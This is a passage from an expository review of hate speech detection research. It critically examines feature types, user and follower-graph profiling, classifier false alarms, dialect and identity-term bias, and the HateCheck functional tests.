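3. They converted the result into an embedding of 600 numbers, using the same general method as Djuric and colleagues.
4. They gave the embedding to a small neural network, which decided whether the tweet was hateful.

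A network trained on Davidson and colleagues' tweets reached an F1 of at least 0.99 in cross-validation with text in the othering format, and 0.96 with the unprocessed text. This comparison may not show that othering features help, because only the hateful tweets had been put into that format. The network could have learned to recognise the format, which would not be available for a new tweet with an unknown label.

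The tests on Burnap and Williams's tweets are more informative, because the classifiers had not trained on them. These are the F1 scores for the hate class:

| Classifier | Religion | Disability | Race | Sexual orientation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression with n-grams, grammar, embeddings and othering | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.43 | 0.47 |
| Neural network with othering | 0.60 | 0.47 | 0.86 | 0.58 |
| Neural network with plain text and othering | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.89 | 0.72 |

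Alorainy and colleagues emphasise four scores, 0.81, 0.71, 0.89 and 0.72, each the best in its column. No single classifier achieved all four, and someone with new tweets would not know in advance which classifier to choose. The published error counts fit the scores only if the precision and recall columns are swapped. With the columns swapped, the third classifier did excellently on race, missing only three hateful tweets and wrongly flagging 13 others. On religion it missed two but wrongly flagged 187.

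All three classifiers used othering features, so the test cannot show how well they would have done without them. Alorainy, Burnap and colleagues (2018) reported much higher scores on these four datasets (0.93, 0.86, 0.97 and 0.98) in an earlier version of the article with the same main title. For those scores they trained and tested on the same collections, and again added the othering terms only to the hateful tweets.

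Other researchers have used typed dependencies without measuring their effect. Schmidt and Wiegand list several, including Nobata and colleagues, and found that only Burnap and Williams had reported a benefit from an experiment that could show one. Some researchers kept only the relations that involved an offensive word, while others kept them all, and nobody had compared the two approaches.

### Part-of-speech tags

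A part-of-speech tag labels a word as a noun, verb, pronoun and so on. Designers can attach the tag to the word, which distinguishes the noun "book" from the verb "book", or use sequences of tags as features. Warner and Hirschberg combined words and tags in their templates.

Sequences of part-of-speech tags are too general to detect othering on their own. Burnap and Williams decided against using them because harmless tweets about Woolwich contained the same sequences as hateful ones. For example, "get them out" and "leave them alone" both consist of a verb, a pronoun and an adverb, but people often used "leave them alone" in these tweets to defend Muslims.

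Schmidt and Wiegand cite only one direct test, in which Xu and colleagues (2012) found no significant improvement from adding part-of-speech tags to word n-grams. Robinson and colleagues' feature selection procedure kept some sequences of tags, so the tags had some statistical relation to the labels, but we can't tell from this how much the score would have fallen without them.

Fixed grammatical patterns have a similar weakness. Alorainy and colleagues describe a method that searched for sentences where the writer says "I hate" something. It flagged "I hate following people", identifying the emotion correctly but failing to distinguish a complaint about Twitter from hate speech.

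### Sentiment and hate verbs

Sentiment analysis estimates whether a text is positive or negative, and some programs also estimate how strongly. Most hate speech is negative, so designers have used sentiment analysis in two main ways. Some count the positive, negative and neutral words in a post and give the counts to the hate speech classifier. Others first run a separate sentiment classifier and pass only the negative posts to the hate speech classifier.

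The second method can reduce false alarms, but each stage misses some hateful posts. If the sentiment filter passes 90% of the hateful posts and the next classifier finds 80% of those, the whole system finds only 72%. The filter is likely to miss posts such as "send them all back home", which has no negative word. It also easily lets through negative posts that are not hateful, such as complaints about trains.

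Schmidt and Wiegand cite no ablation that isolates sentiment. Alorainy and colleagues describe a study in which sentiment features did poorly alone. Single words reached an accuracy of 82.1% there, and patterns built from sentiment words and part-of-speech tags reached 70%. All the features together reached 87%, but this comparison doesn't show which of them raised the accuracy.

Gitari and colleagues combined sentiment with grammar and a specialized lexicon in 2015. According to Schmidt and Wiegand, their system first discarded sentences that expressed no opinion, then looked for negative ones, and finally checked for evidence of hate. Part of that evidence came from a list of "hate verbs", which condone or encourage violence. The system also used grammatical relations selected by hand. A verb such as "kill" is common in harmless posts about video games or football, but a sentence that also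 names an ethnic group is more suspicious, though it could still be a news report about a massacre.

Gitari and colleagues did not run an ablation to show what the grammatical relations added. Schmidt and Wiegand regard purpose-built lexicons as generally effective but give no figure for the hate verbs. The verb list was not publicly available, so other researchers could not test it separately.

### BullySpace

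Some insults depend on facts the post doesn't state. Schmidt and Wiegand give the example "Put on a wig and lipstick and be who you really are", written to a boy on a social network for teenagers. None of the words is abusive. A reader can see that the writer may be mocking the boy's sexuality or gender only if they know that people associate lipstick with girls.

In *Common Sense Reasoning for Detection, Prevention, and Mitigation of Cyberbullying*, Dinakar, Jones and colleagues (2012) tried to supply this knowledge. They started with ConceptNet, a database of everyday facts, such as that a skirt is a form of female attire. They added BullySpace, a set of roughly 200 statements of stereotypes about lesbian, gay, bisexual and transgender people, such as "lipstick is used by girls".

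The program represents each concept as a list of numbers and compares the concepts in a post with four reference concepts: positive, negative, male and female. A standard way to compare two such lists, a and b, is cosine similarity:

similarity(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The result is 1 when the lists point in the same direction and 0 when they have nothing in common. The program treats a post as possible bullying if it is close to both "negative" and the opposite of the recipient's gender. The lipstick remark is close to "female", so it counts as suspicious when the recipient is a boy. Unlike a classifier that uses only the text, the program therefore needs the recipient's gender. It could also flag a friend's sincere encouragement to a transgender girl whose profile still lists her as male.

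To find subtle cases, Dinakar and colleagues collected posts that users or moderators of the social network Formspring had reported as bullying. They trained ordinary classifiers on YouTube comments, took the features that best predicted abuse, and used them to remove the openly profane or negative posts. Annotators then picked out the remaining posts that concerned the relevant stereotypes. Those word features would probably miss anything BullySpace detects in this set. But because people had already reported every post, the set cannot show how often BullySpace would flag ordinary conversation about clothes and make-up.

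Schmidt and Wiegand knew of no attempt other than BullySpace to detect hate speech with a knowledge base, and they do not report how much it adds to a word-based classifier. They attribute the lack of other attempts to the work of writing the statements by hand. BullySpace's 200 statements cover one kind of bullying, and detecting anti-Semitism or racism would require a new set for each.

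## Do facts about the author and the network improve detection?

BullySpace needs the recipient's gender to classify a remark about lipstick. Other researchers have given their classifiers facts about the writer. Someone who has posted hate speech before may well do so again, and the same words can mean different things from different people. Mishra, Yannakoudakis and Shutova (2021), in *Modeling Users and Online Communities for Abuse Detection*, give the example "Had an accident, women can't drive it seems!", which a woman might write as a joke about herself and a man as an insult to women.

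Some of these facts are simple, such as the author's gender and location, the age of the account and the number of followers. Others take more work to collect, such as the author's earlier posts and position in the social network. Researchers represent the network as a graph, in which each account is a node and an edge joins two accounts if one follows or retweets the other. People tend to connect with others like themselves, a tendency sociologists call homophily, so an author's connections may be evidence about what the author posts.

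### Gender, location and length

Twitter did not record its users' gender, so Waseem and Hovy guessed it by comparing the names in each profile with lists of male and female names and looking for other clues such as pronouns and titles. They identified 50% of the users as men and 2% as women, and could not classify the other 48%. Men made up 50.2% of the users who had sent sexist tweets and 50.9% of those who had sent neither sexist nor racist ones, so gender could hardly separate the two groups.

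Few users disclosed their location, so Waseem and Hovy also searched for place names and time zones. They used the lengths of the tweets, the profile descriptions and the words in them as features.

| Features | F1 |
|---|---|
| Character n-grams | 73.89 |
| With gender | 73.93 |
| With length | 73.66 |
| With gender and location | 73.62 |
| With gender, location and length | 73.47 |

Adding gender raised the score by 0.04 points, which was not statistically significant. Adding gender and location together lowered it by 0.27 points, a small but statistically significant loss (p = 0.0355). Length probably added nothing because the character counts already reflect it.

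Fehn Unsvåg and Gambäck (2018), in *The Effects of User Features on Twitter Hate Speech Detection*, identified the gender of more users in the same corpus, leaving 36% unclassified, and gender still did not help. They also tested other user features, and added a Portuguese and a German dataset. Their logistic regression model started from n-grams, and these are its average F1 scores:

| Added features | English | Portuguese | German |
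|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.65 |
| Gender | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| Numbers of followers and friends | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Numbers of tweets and likes | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.68 |
| Profile settings and public lists | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.71 |
| All of these | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.65 |

"Friends" here are the accounts that a user follows. The German column is weak evidence, because the test set had only 103 tweets and the classifier using n-grams found just one of the 33 hateful ones. In the other two languages, the numbers of followers and friends improved scores most consistently, by one or two points.

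The averages weight each class by its size, so they understate the change in the hate class. With all the user features, the English classifier found 1,048 of 1,444 hateful tweets, or 73%. With n-grams alone, it found 58% according to the published recall but 43% according to the published counts, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

It is also unclear why the features helped, since Fehn Unsvåg and Gambäck had found no characteristic that distinguished the hateful users from the rest. The classifier may have partly recognised individual users. Only 539 users wrote the 4,968 hateful English tweets, and the researchers do not report keeping each user's tweets entirely within either the training or the test data. One hateful account had about 228,000 followers and followed nobody, so those two counts alone could almost identify it.

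### Words that depend on who writes them

In a linear model, a fact such as "the author lives in India" adds the same amount to the score of every tweet from India, regardless of its words. Hasanuzzaman and colleagues instead let the author's background change the representation of each word. They collected 17.2 million tweets that contained ethnic slurs or insults and 41.3 million that did not. They estimated each author's gender and age group from their language, and took the country from place names, the phone's location or the profile.

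They then trained embeddings in which every word has a shared vector of 100 numbers and another 100 for each gender, age group and country. For a word in a tweet by an American man over 35, the shared vector is joined end to end with those for "man", "over 35" and "USA". They represented each tweet by the minimum, maximum and mean of each number across its words, plus the values one standard deviation above and below the mean, and classified it with a support vector machine.

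Hasanuzzaman and colleagues tested this on 2,209 tweets that crowd workers had labelled as racist or not.

| Features | F1 |
|---|---|
| Character n-grams | 61.3 |
| Character n-grams, with age, gender and country | 61.0 |
| Ordinary word embeddings | 66.8 |
| Ordinary word embeddings, with age, gender and country | 70.5 |
| Embeddings that vary by gender | 68.0 |
| Embeddings that vary by age | 71.9 |
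| Embeddings that vary by country | 73.4 |
| Embeddings that vary by all three | 76.3 |

The 9.5-point gain over ordinary embeddings is far larger than any gain Waseem and Hovy found. Country helped most and gender least. But the workers who labelled the tweets could see each author's age, gender and location. If they judged the same words more harshly from some people than from others, the classifier scored higher by reproducing those differences.

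Country may also have worked as a shortcut. About 52% of the labelled tweets from the United States were racist, compared with 34% of those from India, so a classifier could gain by labelling Indian tweets racist less often. The full version also used 400 numbers per word, while the ordinary embeddings used 100. Hasanuzzaman and colleagues did not test 400-number ordinary embeddings, so some of the gain may have come from size alone.

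### Posting history

An author's earlier posts are more direct evidence than age or gender. Dadvar, Trieschnigg and colleagues (2013), in *Improving cyberbullying detection with user context*, reported that information about users improved the detection of bullying. They measured a user's history by counting the obscene words in past posts, according to Chaudhry and Lease (2020) in *You Are What You Tweet*. Such a count can distinguish habitual swearing from a single outburst, but, like a word filter, it can wrongly implicate a football fan who swears often and miss a bigot who writes politely.

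Other researchers scored the users themselves. *Expert knowledge for automatic detection of bullies in social networks* (Dadvar, Trieschnigg and de Jong) used experts' knowledge to give YouTube users a "bulliness" score based on their past activity. *Effective hate-speech detection in Twitter data using recurrent neural networks* (Pitsilis, Ramampiaro and Langseth, 2018) gave its classifier each user's tendency towards racism or sexism. Its public corpus of 16,000 tweets appears to be Waseem and Hovy's, in which nine accounts wrote all the racist tweets, so the account almost determines the label.

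Chaudhry and Lease averaged the word embeddings of each author's 20 latest tweets and added the result to the representation of the tweet they wanted to classify. They tested the classifier with the data split by tweet, so that the same user could appear in both training and test data, and with the data split by user, which prevents this overlap. The table gives F1 for the hateful class.

| Dataset | By tweet, text only | By tweet, with history | By user, text only | By user, with history |
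|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waseem and Hovy (sexism only) | 70.7 | 81.9 | 37.8 | 40.8 |
| Davidson and colleagues | 33.6 | 34.1 | 31.0 | 30.3 |
| A mixture of the two | 76.4 | 79.8 | 68.5 | 69.8 |

On Waseem and Hovy's tweets, adding the author's tweet history improved the score by 11 points when the same users could appear in both the training and test sets, but by only three when they could not. All of an author's tweets come with the same 20-tweet average, so the classifier can learn to recognize the author from it. This can help a platform that sees the same users every day, but the 11-point gain is weak evidence of how well the classifier would judge someone new.

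User history did not improve detection on Davidson and colleagues' tweets, partly because about 28% of them came from users for whom Chaudhry and Lease could retrieve at most five other tweets. The "history" consists of each user's latest tweets, so it may include some posted after the labelled ones. It clearly helped in one case, where the hashtag "#FeminismIsAwful" elsewhere in a user's timeline pointed to the right label for an ambiguous tweet about women's pay.

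### Aggressive and bullying accounts

Chatzakou, Kourtellis and colleagues (2017), in *Mean Birds*, classified whole accounts by how their owners behave and whom they know. They proceeded as follows:

1. They collected a million random tweets and 650,000 with hashtags related to Gamergate, an online controversy about video games that led to severe harassment.
2. They removed obvious spammers and grouped each remaining user's tweets into sessions with no gap longer than eight hours.
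3. Five crowd workers read a batch of five to ten tweets from each user and labelled the user as a bully, an aggressor, a spammer or normal. An aggressor had posted at least one tweet meant to harm or insult, and a bully had done so repeatedly on the same topic.
4. They calculated 30 features of each user. Eleven came from a graph of 1.2 million accounts, such as the ratio of followers to friends, how often the user's connections were mutual, and how many of the user's contacts were connected to each other.
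5. They discarded the features that did not distinguish the groups and trained a random forest on the rest.

Once spammers had been removed from the data, the three most informative features were the number of friends, the number of followers, and the ratio between them. Measures of hateful and obscene vocabulary were dropped in the fifth step because bullies and aggressors used such words only slightly more than normal users. However, Chatzakou and colleagues did not test word or character n-grams, so they showed only that their network features outperformed a small set of text measures, not the strongest text features available.

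With spammers removed from the data, the classifier had an average AUC of 0.907. AUC measures how well a classifier ranks cases, whatever the threshold, so it can be high even when detection is poor. For aggressors, the AUC was 0.81, but the classifier found only 11% of them, about five of roughly 44. It found 61% of the bullies, and 56% of the users it labeled as bullies were bullies.

### Author profiles from the follower graph

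In *Author Profiling for Hate Speech Detection*, Mishra, Yannakoudakis and colleagues (2019) returned to classifying tweets. They built a graph of 1,836 authors from Waseem and Hovy's corpus, with 7,561 edges, each joining two authors if either followed the other. They then used a graph embedding, which gives each author a short vector of numbers, so that authors with similar surroundings in the graph get similar vectors.

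The program they used, node2vec, treats a graph much as a word embedding program treats text. It takes walks along the edges from node to node, and reads each walk as if it were a sentence and the authors were its words. It then adjusts the vectors so that each author's vector predicts the authors who appear nearby, by maximising

Σ log P(N(v) | v)

where the sum runs over all authors v, and N(v) is the set of authors that the walks find near v. Two people who follow the same crowd end up with similar vectors even if they don't follow each other. About 400 authors had no edges, and they all received the same vector of zeros.

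Mishra and colleagues added these 200-number profiles to character n-grams in a logistic regression model. They also trained a decision-tree model on the profiles alone, which classified tweets without reading them. These are the F1 scores:

| Features | All classes, weighted | Racism | Sexism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character n-grams | 83.81 | 72.28 | 72.09 |
| Author profile only | 71.26 | 0.61 | 70.88 |
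| Both | 87.57 | 75.09 | 82.47 |

For sexism, a classifier that used only the author's connections did almost as well as one that used only the tweet's text, and combining the two did far better than either alone. The combined model correctly classified some tweets with no hostile words, such as one that says only that a woman's response is "pretty terrifying". The annotators had considered the surrounding conversation, and the author's connections may have substituted for it.

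Author profiles alone did not help detect racist tweets. Only five authors of racist tweets remained, and they were either isolated in the graph or closely connected to authors of sexist and harmless tweets.

The gain for sexism probably overstates what the graph contributes. Mishra and colleagues split the data by tweet, and an author's profile is the same for every tweet, so a classifier can use it to identify the author, just as it could with Chaudhry and Lease's timelines. Mishra and colleagues attributed the gain to close connections among the 527 users who posted sexist tweets, and their plots do show these users clustering together. Testing on authors absent from the training data would show how much of the gain comes from the clusters and how much from recognising individuals.

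A follow-up, *Abusive Language Detection with Graph Convolutional Networks* (2019), added tweets to the graph as nodes, so that an author's profile also reflected how the author and their contacts wrote. According to the 2021 review by Mishra and colleagues, F1 rose to 79.49 for racism and 84.44 for sexism. The review also reports that another team gained five points by using a retweet graph on Founta and colleagues' tweets. This suggests that the benefit is not limited to the few prolific users in Waseem and Hovy's data.

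### Hateful users in the retweet graph

Ribeiro, Calais and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing and Detecting Hateful Users on Twitter*, classified users rather than posts. They collected a retweet graph of 100,386 users with about 2.3 million edges, and up to 200 tweets from each user. To avoid labelling only people who use certain keywords, they gave a score of 1 to users of words that occur mainly in hate speech, then spread the scores through the graph over several rounds. They sampled from four score bands, so the sample included users who were connected to them but had never written the words. Crowd workers judged 4,972 profiles and found 544 hateful users.

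The hateful users formed a tight group. About 41% of their retweets were of other hateful users, which Ribeiro and colleagues calculate is 71 times the rate expected from their share of the graph.

Ribeiro and colleagues exploited this with GraphSage, a neural network that learns to combine a user's features with those of the user's neighbours. The neighbours need no labels, so GraphSage also used information from the other 95,000 users. The researchers compared it with boosted decision trees, which used only the user's own features. The text features were averaged word embeddings. The profile features included the numbers of tweets and followers, and measures of how central the user was in the graph.

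| Method | Features | AUC (%) | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision trees | Text | 88.4 | 52.0 |
| Decision trees | Text and profile | 88.4 | 52.0 |
| GraphSage | Text | 94.9 | 65.9 |
| GraphSage | Text and profile | 95.4 | 67.0 |

GraphSage ranks a randomly chosen hateful user above a randomly chosen normal one about 95% of the time, compared with 88% for the trees. The profile features added almost nothing to either method, even though they included centrality. Information about the neighbours did help, especially how they wrote.

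Nobata and colleagues' comparison showed that averaged word embeddings are a fairly weak text baseline, and n-grams might have narrowed the gap. The sampling could also have favoured the graph method, because Ribeiro and colleagues used the same graph to choose whom to label. They avoided this problem in a second test, where the task was to pick out 668 users whom Twitter later suspended. GraphSage again did better, with an AUC of 93.3% against 88.6%.

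### What do hateful users have in common?

The studies differ on how hateful users compare with normal users. Chatzakou and colleagues found that bullies and aggressors had older accounts than normal users and used more hashtags and links. Ribeiro and colleagues found that hateful users had newer accounts and used fewer hashtags and links. They also found that the typical hateful user was more central in their graph than the typical normal user. Sousa (2019), in *Feature extraction and selection for automatic hate speech detection on Twitter*, found instead that centrality fell as users' tendency towards hate rose.

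The samples differ, and so do the groups, since a bully in the Gamergate dispute may not resemble someone who spreads racist propaganda. But a classifier that learned from one of these datasets to treat new accounts as suspicious would be wrong on another. Within a single dataset, however, Sousa found that gender, history, account data and measures of each user's immediate network together raised the F-score by 5.7% and recall of hate speech by 7%.

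*Conversation-Based Multimodal Abuse Detection Through Text and Graph Embeddings* (2025) combines embeddings of the messages with embeddings of the conversation's graph, which represents who is talking to whom. This graph describes the exchange in which a message appears, so it depends less on the author's reputation than a follower graph does.

### Judging posts by their author

The most obvious objection to these methods is that they can treat people as guilty by association. A journalist who follows extremists, or an activist who argues with them, may have much the same connections as the extremists' supporters. The follower graph of Mishra and colleagues links two people if either follows the other, so hateful accounts can change someone's profile in the graph by following them. People also tend to connect with others of the same religion or ethnicity. A graph embedding can therefore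 reflect these traits even if nobody enters them as features.

In their 2021 review, Mishra and colleagues accept part of this objection. They warn that a classifier given gender or race may treat every comment from one group as abusive, and they consider patterns learned from a social graph safer. Their evidence is that richer profiles improved precision on Waseem and Hovy's corpus, but this does not show that the remaining errors fall evenly across groups. They also recommend using author information to interpret comments, not to label people as abusive, because a platform might otherwise exclude someone who is trying to make amends. Ribeiro and colleagues' classifier is more troubling by that standard because it labels users. It also does not identify which post a moderator should remove. Chatzakou and colleagues suggest having a person review each suspected account before it is suspended.

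A user's past posts can also mislead a classifier, because people change. Chaudhry and Lease propose giving old posts less weight, or considering only recent ones, so that past behavior counts less against a user who has reformed. New accounts have no history and few connections, and a suspended user can open one in minutes. The classifier then has to rely on the text, so author features are least useful against people who open new accounts to evade detection.

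Profiling authors makes their privacy harder to protect. A profile that predicts hate speech may also reveal a user's beliefs and social circle, and Mishra and colleagues warn that publishing the profiles or the trained models could expose identifiable people. Using the author's identity to excuse harmless posts also threatens privacy, because a platform has to know or guess a speaker's ethnicity to recognise that a slur is friendly when used within the group. Chaudhry and Lease note that some users may want to opt out and that European law gives people a right to be forgotten. They answer that platforms already track repeat offenders and cannot ignore such a strong signal. That argument may hold for platforms, but it does not settle whether users should have to accept profiling.

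Outside researchers have trouble getting the data these classifiers need, which covers accounts as well as tweets. Chaudhry and Lease had to drop racism from their experiment because tweets had been deleted, and Twitter later raised the price of its data, which made timelines and follower lists even harder to collect. The platforms hold all of this information, so they can build such classifiers even where nobody else can check them.

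## Why do the classifiers flag posts that are not hateful?

Most feature-based classifiers used only the text of a post. Davidson and colleagues built a typical one in 2017 and described its mistakes in unusual detail. More than half of the tweets it classified as hate speech were not hateful, according to their annotators' labels.

### Three models and one label

The classifier used these features of each tweet:

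- single words, word pairs and runs of three words, stemmed and weighted by TF-IDF
- part-of-speech tags, also singly and in runs of two and three
- two readability scores
- sentiment scores from a word list made for social media
- counts of hashtags, mentions, retweets and web addresses
- the numbers of characters, words and syllables

Readability formulas estimate how hard a text is from the length of its sentences and words. Davidson and colleagues treated every tweet as one sentence, which reduces the standard Flesch Reading Ease formula to:

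reading ease = 206.835 − 1.015 × words − 84.6 × (syllables / words)

A higher score means the text is easier to read. Like the other features on the list, the score describes vocabulary or style. None of these features shows who wrote the tweet or whether the writer was quoting somebody.

Davidson and colleagues trained three one-versus-rest logistic regression models. The first separated hate speech from everything else, the second did the same for offensive tweets, and the third did so for tweets that were neither. Each tweet got the label of the model that gave the highest probability.

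Suppose a tweet with one slur scores 0.27 on the hate model and 0.70 on the offensive model, so the program labels it offensive. If each additional slur adds 1.5 to the hate model's weighted sum and leaves the other model's unchanged, a tweet with three slurs scores 0.88 for hate. The program then labels it hate speech, even if the writer is joking with friends.

### Why most of the flags were wrong

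The classifier's precision on hate speech is low, at 0.44, because of the class sizes. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) lists these sizes for the public version of the dataset, and Davidson and colleagues give the approximate error rates.

| Annotators' label | Tweets | Classified as hate speech | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 1,430 | 61% | 870 |
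| Offensive | 19,190 | 5% | 960 |
| Neither | 4,163 | 2% | 80 |

Davidson and colleagues' classifier put more offensive tweets than hateful ones in the hate class. The researchers emphasise that only 5% of the offensive tweets ended up there, but there were 13 times as many offensive tweets as hateful ones.

Even that figure may be too favourable, since the final model labelled the same tweets it had trained on, and the published scores may come from those predictions. Two of the researchers later trained a simpler logistic regression model, using only n-grams, on 80% of the tweets and tested it on the rest. *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber, 2019) reports that its precision on hate speech was 0.32, its recall 0.53 and its F1 0.40. About two out of three of its hate speech flags on new tweets were therefore wrong, though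 the missing features may explain some of the drop from the original model's scores.

The overlap also means that, in the error analysis, the final model disagreed with labels it had already seen. Regularisation makes some disagreement normal, but the errors follow a pattern, which suggests that the features lacked the information needed to correct them.

### Slurs, song lyrics and a good actor

The tweets that Davidson and colleagues' classifier rated most likely to be hate speech usually contained several racist or homophobic slurs. Many were vicious attacks that it labeled correctly, but many of the tweets it wrongly flagged also contained more than one slur. Some of these came from people who used a variant of the n-word ending in "a" in everyday conversation, often alongside a sexist word. Others quoted rap lyrics, including one line about disloyal women that turned up repeatedly.

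Harmless tweets that the classifier flagged as hateful or offensive tended to mention race or sexuality. In one, a gay man wrote "He's a damn good actor" and was delighted that an openly gay performer had the lead in a major film. The tweet contained a mild swear word and two words for gay people, one of which is also used as an insult. The classifier gives each of these words the same weight whether the tweet is praise or abuse.

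The classifier also learned from annotators who tended to label racist and homophobic terms hateful but sexist terms only offensive. It is therefore more likely to label a post hateful for quoting a lyric with a racist word than for quoting one with a sexist word.

Some of the false alarms were the annotators' mistakes. For example, the classifier caught a tweet they had missed, which claimed that white people needed weapons to defend themselves against "subhuman trash". Davidson and colleagues found only a few such cases, so correcting their labels would probably not raise the precision much.

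### What a third label changes

Davidson and colleagues credit the separate "offensive" label with preventing most confusion between rudeness and hate. Annotators can label a rude tweet offensive, so fewer rude tweets enter the training data as hate speech. The classifier also gives each tweet the label with the highest probability. If the hate model gives a tweet 0.60 and the offensive model gives it 0.70, the tweet is labeled offensive, whereas a two-label classifier with a threshold of 0.5 would flag it as hate speech.

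The separate label for offensive tweets doesn't otherwise help the hate model. In a one-versus-rest scheme, the model learns to separate hate speech from all other tweets, just as it would if offensive and harmless tweets shared one label. It still has to distinguish friendly uses of a slur from hostile ones using the same features.

The new label can also be a false accusation. The 2019 study reports an objection by Waseem and colleagues, who argued that the "a" variant should never count as offensive because it is so common in African American English. Davidson and colleagues found this reasonable for African American speakers but asked what should happen when a white user directs the word at a black one, a question that cannot be settled from the text alone.

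### African American English

African American English is a variety of English used by many African Americans and some other people. To test whether classifiers are more likely to flag posts written in it, Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber trained a logistic regression model on each of five Twitter datasets, including one that Golbeck and colleagues had labelled for harassment. They then ran the models on tweets collected by Blodgett and colleagues, who had used census data and the tweets' locations to estimate how closely the language of each tweet matched that of different ethnic groups.

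The researchers selected users whose language strongly matched one group. This gave 1.1 million "black-aligned" and 14.5 million "white-aligned" tweets. They drew 1,000 random samples of 1,000 tweets from each set and averaged the share of tweets that each model put in each class.

| Training data | Label | Black-aligned | White-aligned | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waseem and Hovy | Sexist | 8.3% | 4.8% | 1.7 |
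| Waseem | Sexist | 2.3% | 1.2% | 2.0 |
| Davidson and colleagues, 2017 | Hate speech | 4.9% | 1.9% | 2.6 |
| Davidson and colleagues, 2017 | Offensive | 17.3% | 6.5% | 2.7 |
| Golbeck and colleagues | Harassment | 3.2% | 2.3% | 1.4 |
| Founta and colleagues | Hateful | 11.1% | 6.1% | 1.8 |
| Founta and colleagues | Abusive | 17.8% | 8.0% | 2.2 |

The one clear exception was the racism class in Waseem and Hovy's data, which the model assigned to a smaller share of black-aligned tweets (0.1%) than white-aligned tweets (0.3%). Most of the racist examples in that data were about Islam, so the model rarely labelled anything else as racist. Waseem's dataset had labels from feminist and anti-racist activists, but the model trained on it did no better than the others on sexism.

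Nobody had labelled the test tweets, so a higher rate of flags does not prove a higher rate of errors. The two groups of tweets might differ in how often they are abusive, and they differ in vocabulary. The "a" variant of the n-word was 15 times as common in the black-aligned tweets. The researchers therefore ran a second experiment that compared only tweets containing the same word. Among tweets with that variant, the model trained on the 2017 data labelled 58% of the black-aligned ones as hate speech and 65% of the white-aligned ones, which reverses the gap. Much of the original difference in hate speech labels probably came from the word itself. Vocabulary does not explain all of the difference, though, since among tweets with a common sexist word, the model trained on Founta and colleagues' data labelled 7.4% of the black-aligned ones hateful and 2.7% of the white-aligned ones.

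Sap and colleagues measured errors directly on labelled test tweets. They trained neural networks but report similar findings from early experiments with other classifiers. On the 2017 data, among tweets whose correct label was not "offensive", the network wrongly labelled 46% of those in African American English as offensive, compared with 9% of those in white-aligned English. The tweets counted include some hateful ones. On Founta and colleagues' data, the false alarm rates for abuse were 26% and 4.5%.

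False alarms for hate speech were rarer, and on the 2017 data they were less common for African American English (0.8%, against 3.8%). The third label seems to have moved much of the bias from "hateful" to "offensive". A platform that used this classifier to remove only hate speech would therefore do less harm than one that also removed offensive tweets.

The labels are part of the problem. Sap and colleagues found a correlation of 0.42 between a tweet's resemblance to African American English and the "offensive" label in the 2017 data. If annotators wrongly labelled friendly tweets offensive, a classifier that repeats the mistake is scored as correct, so the measured false alarm rates may be too low.

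Sap and colleagues trained a logistic regression model on the individual words in Founta and colleagues' tweet dataset. The two words with the highest weights for "hateful" were the "a" variant of the n-word and its plural. When they removed the tweets that contained either word, the correlation between African American English and the "hateful" label fell from 0.14 to 0.05. No single word had a comparable effect on the dialect's correlation with "abusive", so deleting one feature would not solve the wider problem of classifiers flagging harmless posts in the dialect.

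### Names of groups

Classifiers also flag harmless posts because they contain ordinary words for groups of people. In *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017) studied a neural network trained on 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. Early versions gave high toxicity scores to sentences such as "I am a gay man". People often used "gay" as an insult, so the word occurred in 3% of the toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments.

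A feature-based classifier would have the same problem. In Dixon and colleagues' test set, 9.6% of the comments were toxic. If the same share of the training comments was toxic, about 58% of the training comments with the word "gay" were toxic. A naive Bayes score would start at log(0.096 / 0.904), or about −2.2, and the word "gay" would add about 2.5, enough to push an otherwise neutral comment past the threshold.

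Ordinary test data can hide this bias, because "gay" is usually an insult there too. Dixon and colleagues instead wrote templates, such as "I am a [group] person, ask me anything" and "I hate all [group]", and filled them with a list of 51 identity terms. This gave them 77,000 examples, half of them toxic. An unbiased model should make errors equally often whatever the term, so they added up the differences in the false positive rate, which is the share of harmless examples flagged:

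false positive equality difference = Σ |FPR − FPRₜ|

Here FPR is the false positive rate over all examples, FPRₜ is the rate for those with term t, and the sum runs over all terms. A result of zero would mean no group's name causes more false alarms than another's.

### HateCheck

In *HateCheck*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) extended this approach to many more kinds of error. They reviewed earlier research and interviewed 21 people at 16 British, German and American organisations that deal with online hate. They listed 59 abilities that a detector might need and chose 29 that they could test with single English sentences whose correct label was clear. Each became a functional test, a set of short examples that isolates one ability.

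Eighteen of the tests contain hate speech, such as threats, slurs and altered spellings. The other 11 contain harmless sentences that resemble hateful ones, such as "I love immigrants", which differs from "I hate immigrants" by one word. Many of the sentences come from templates that cover seven groups: women, trans people, gay people, black people, disabled people, Muslims and immigrants. Five trained annotators checked every example and agreed almost perfectly, with a kappa of 0.93. Röttger and colleagues had 3,728 examples after removing the unclear cases.

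They tested BERT, a neural network that learns general patterns from a large body of text before researchers adapt it to a task. They adapted one copy to the 2017 data of Davidson and colleagues and another to Founta and colleagues' data. They also tested two commercial systems, Perspective and SiftNinja. This table gives the percentage of harmless examples that three of the systems classified correctly:

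| Harmless examples | BERT, 2017 data | BERT, Founta data | Perspective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swearing that attacks nobody | 99 | 100 | 98 |
| Reclaimed slurs | 40 | 33 | 28 |
| "No [group] deserves to die." | 13 | 12 | 4 |
| "I live with two [group]." | 21 | 59 | 84 |
| "[Group] are great." | 22 | 53 | 54 |
| "Statements like '[group] are scum' are deeply hurtful." | 27 | 33 | 16 |
| "You have to stop calling [group] disgusting." | 29 | 30 | 18 |

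SiftNinja did better on most of these rows, but only because it flagged very little. It found 9% of the hateful examples.

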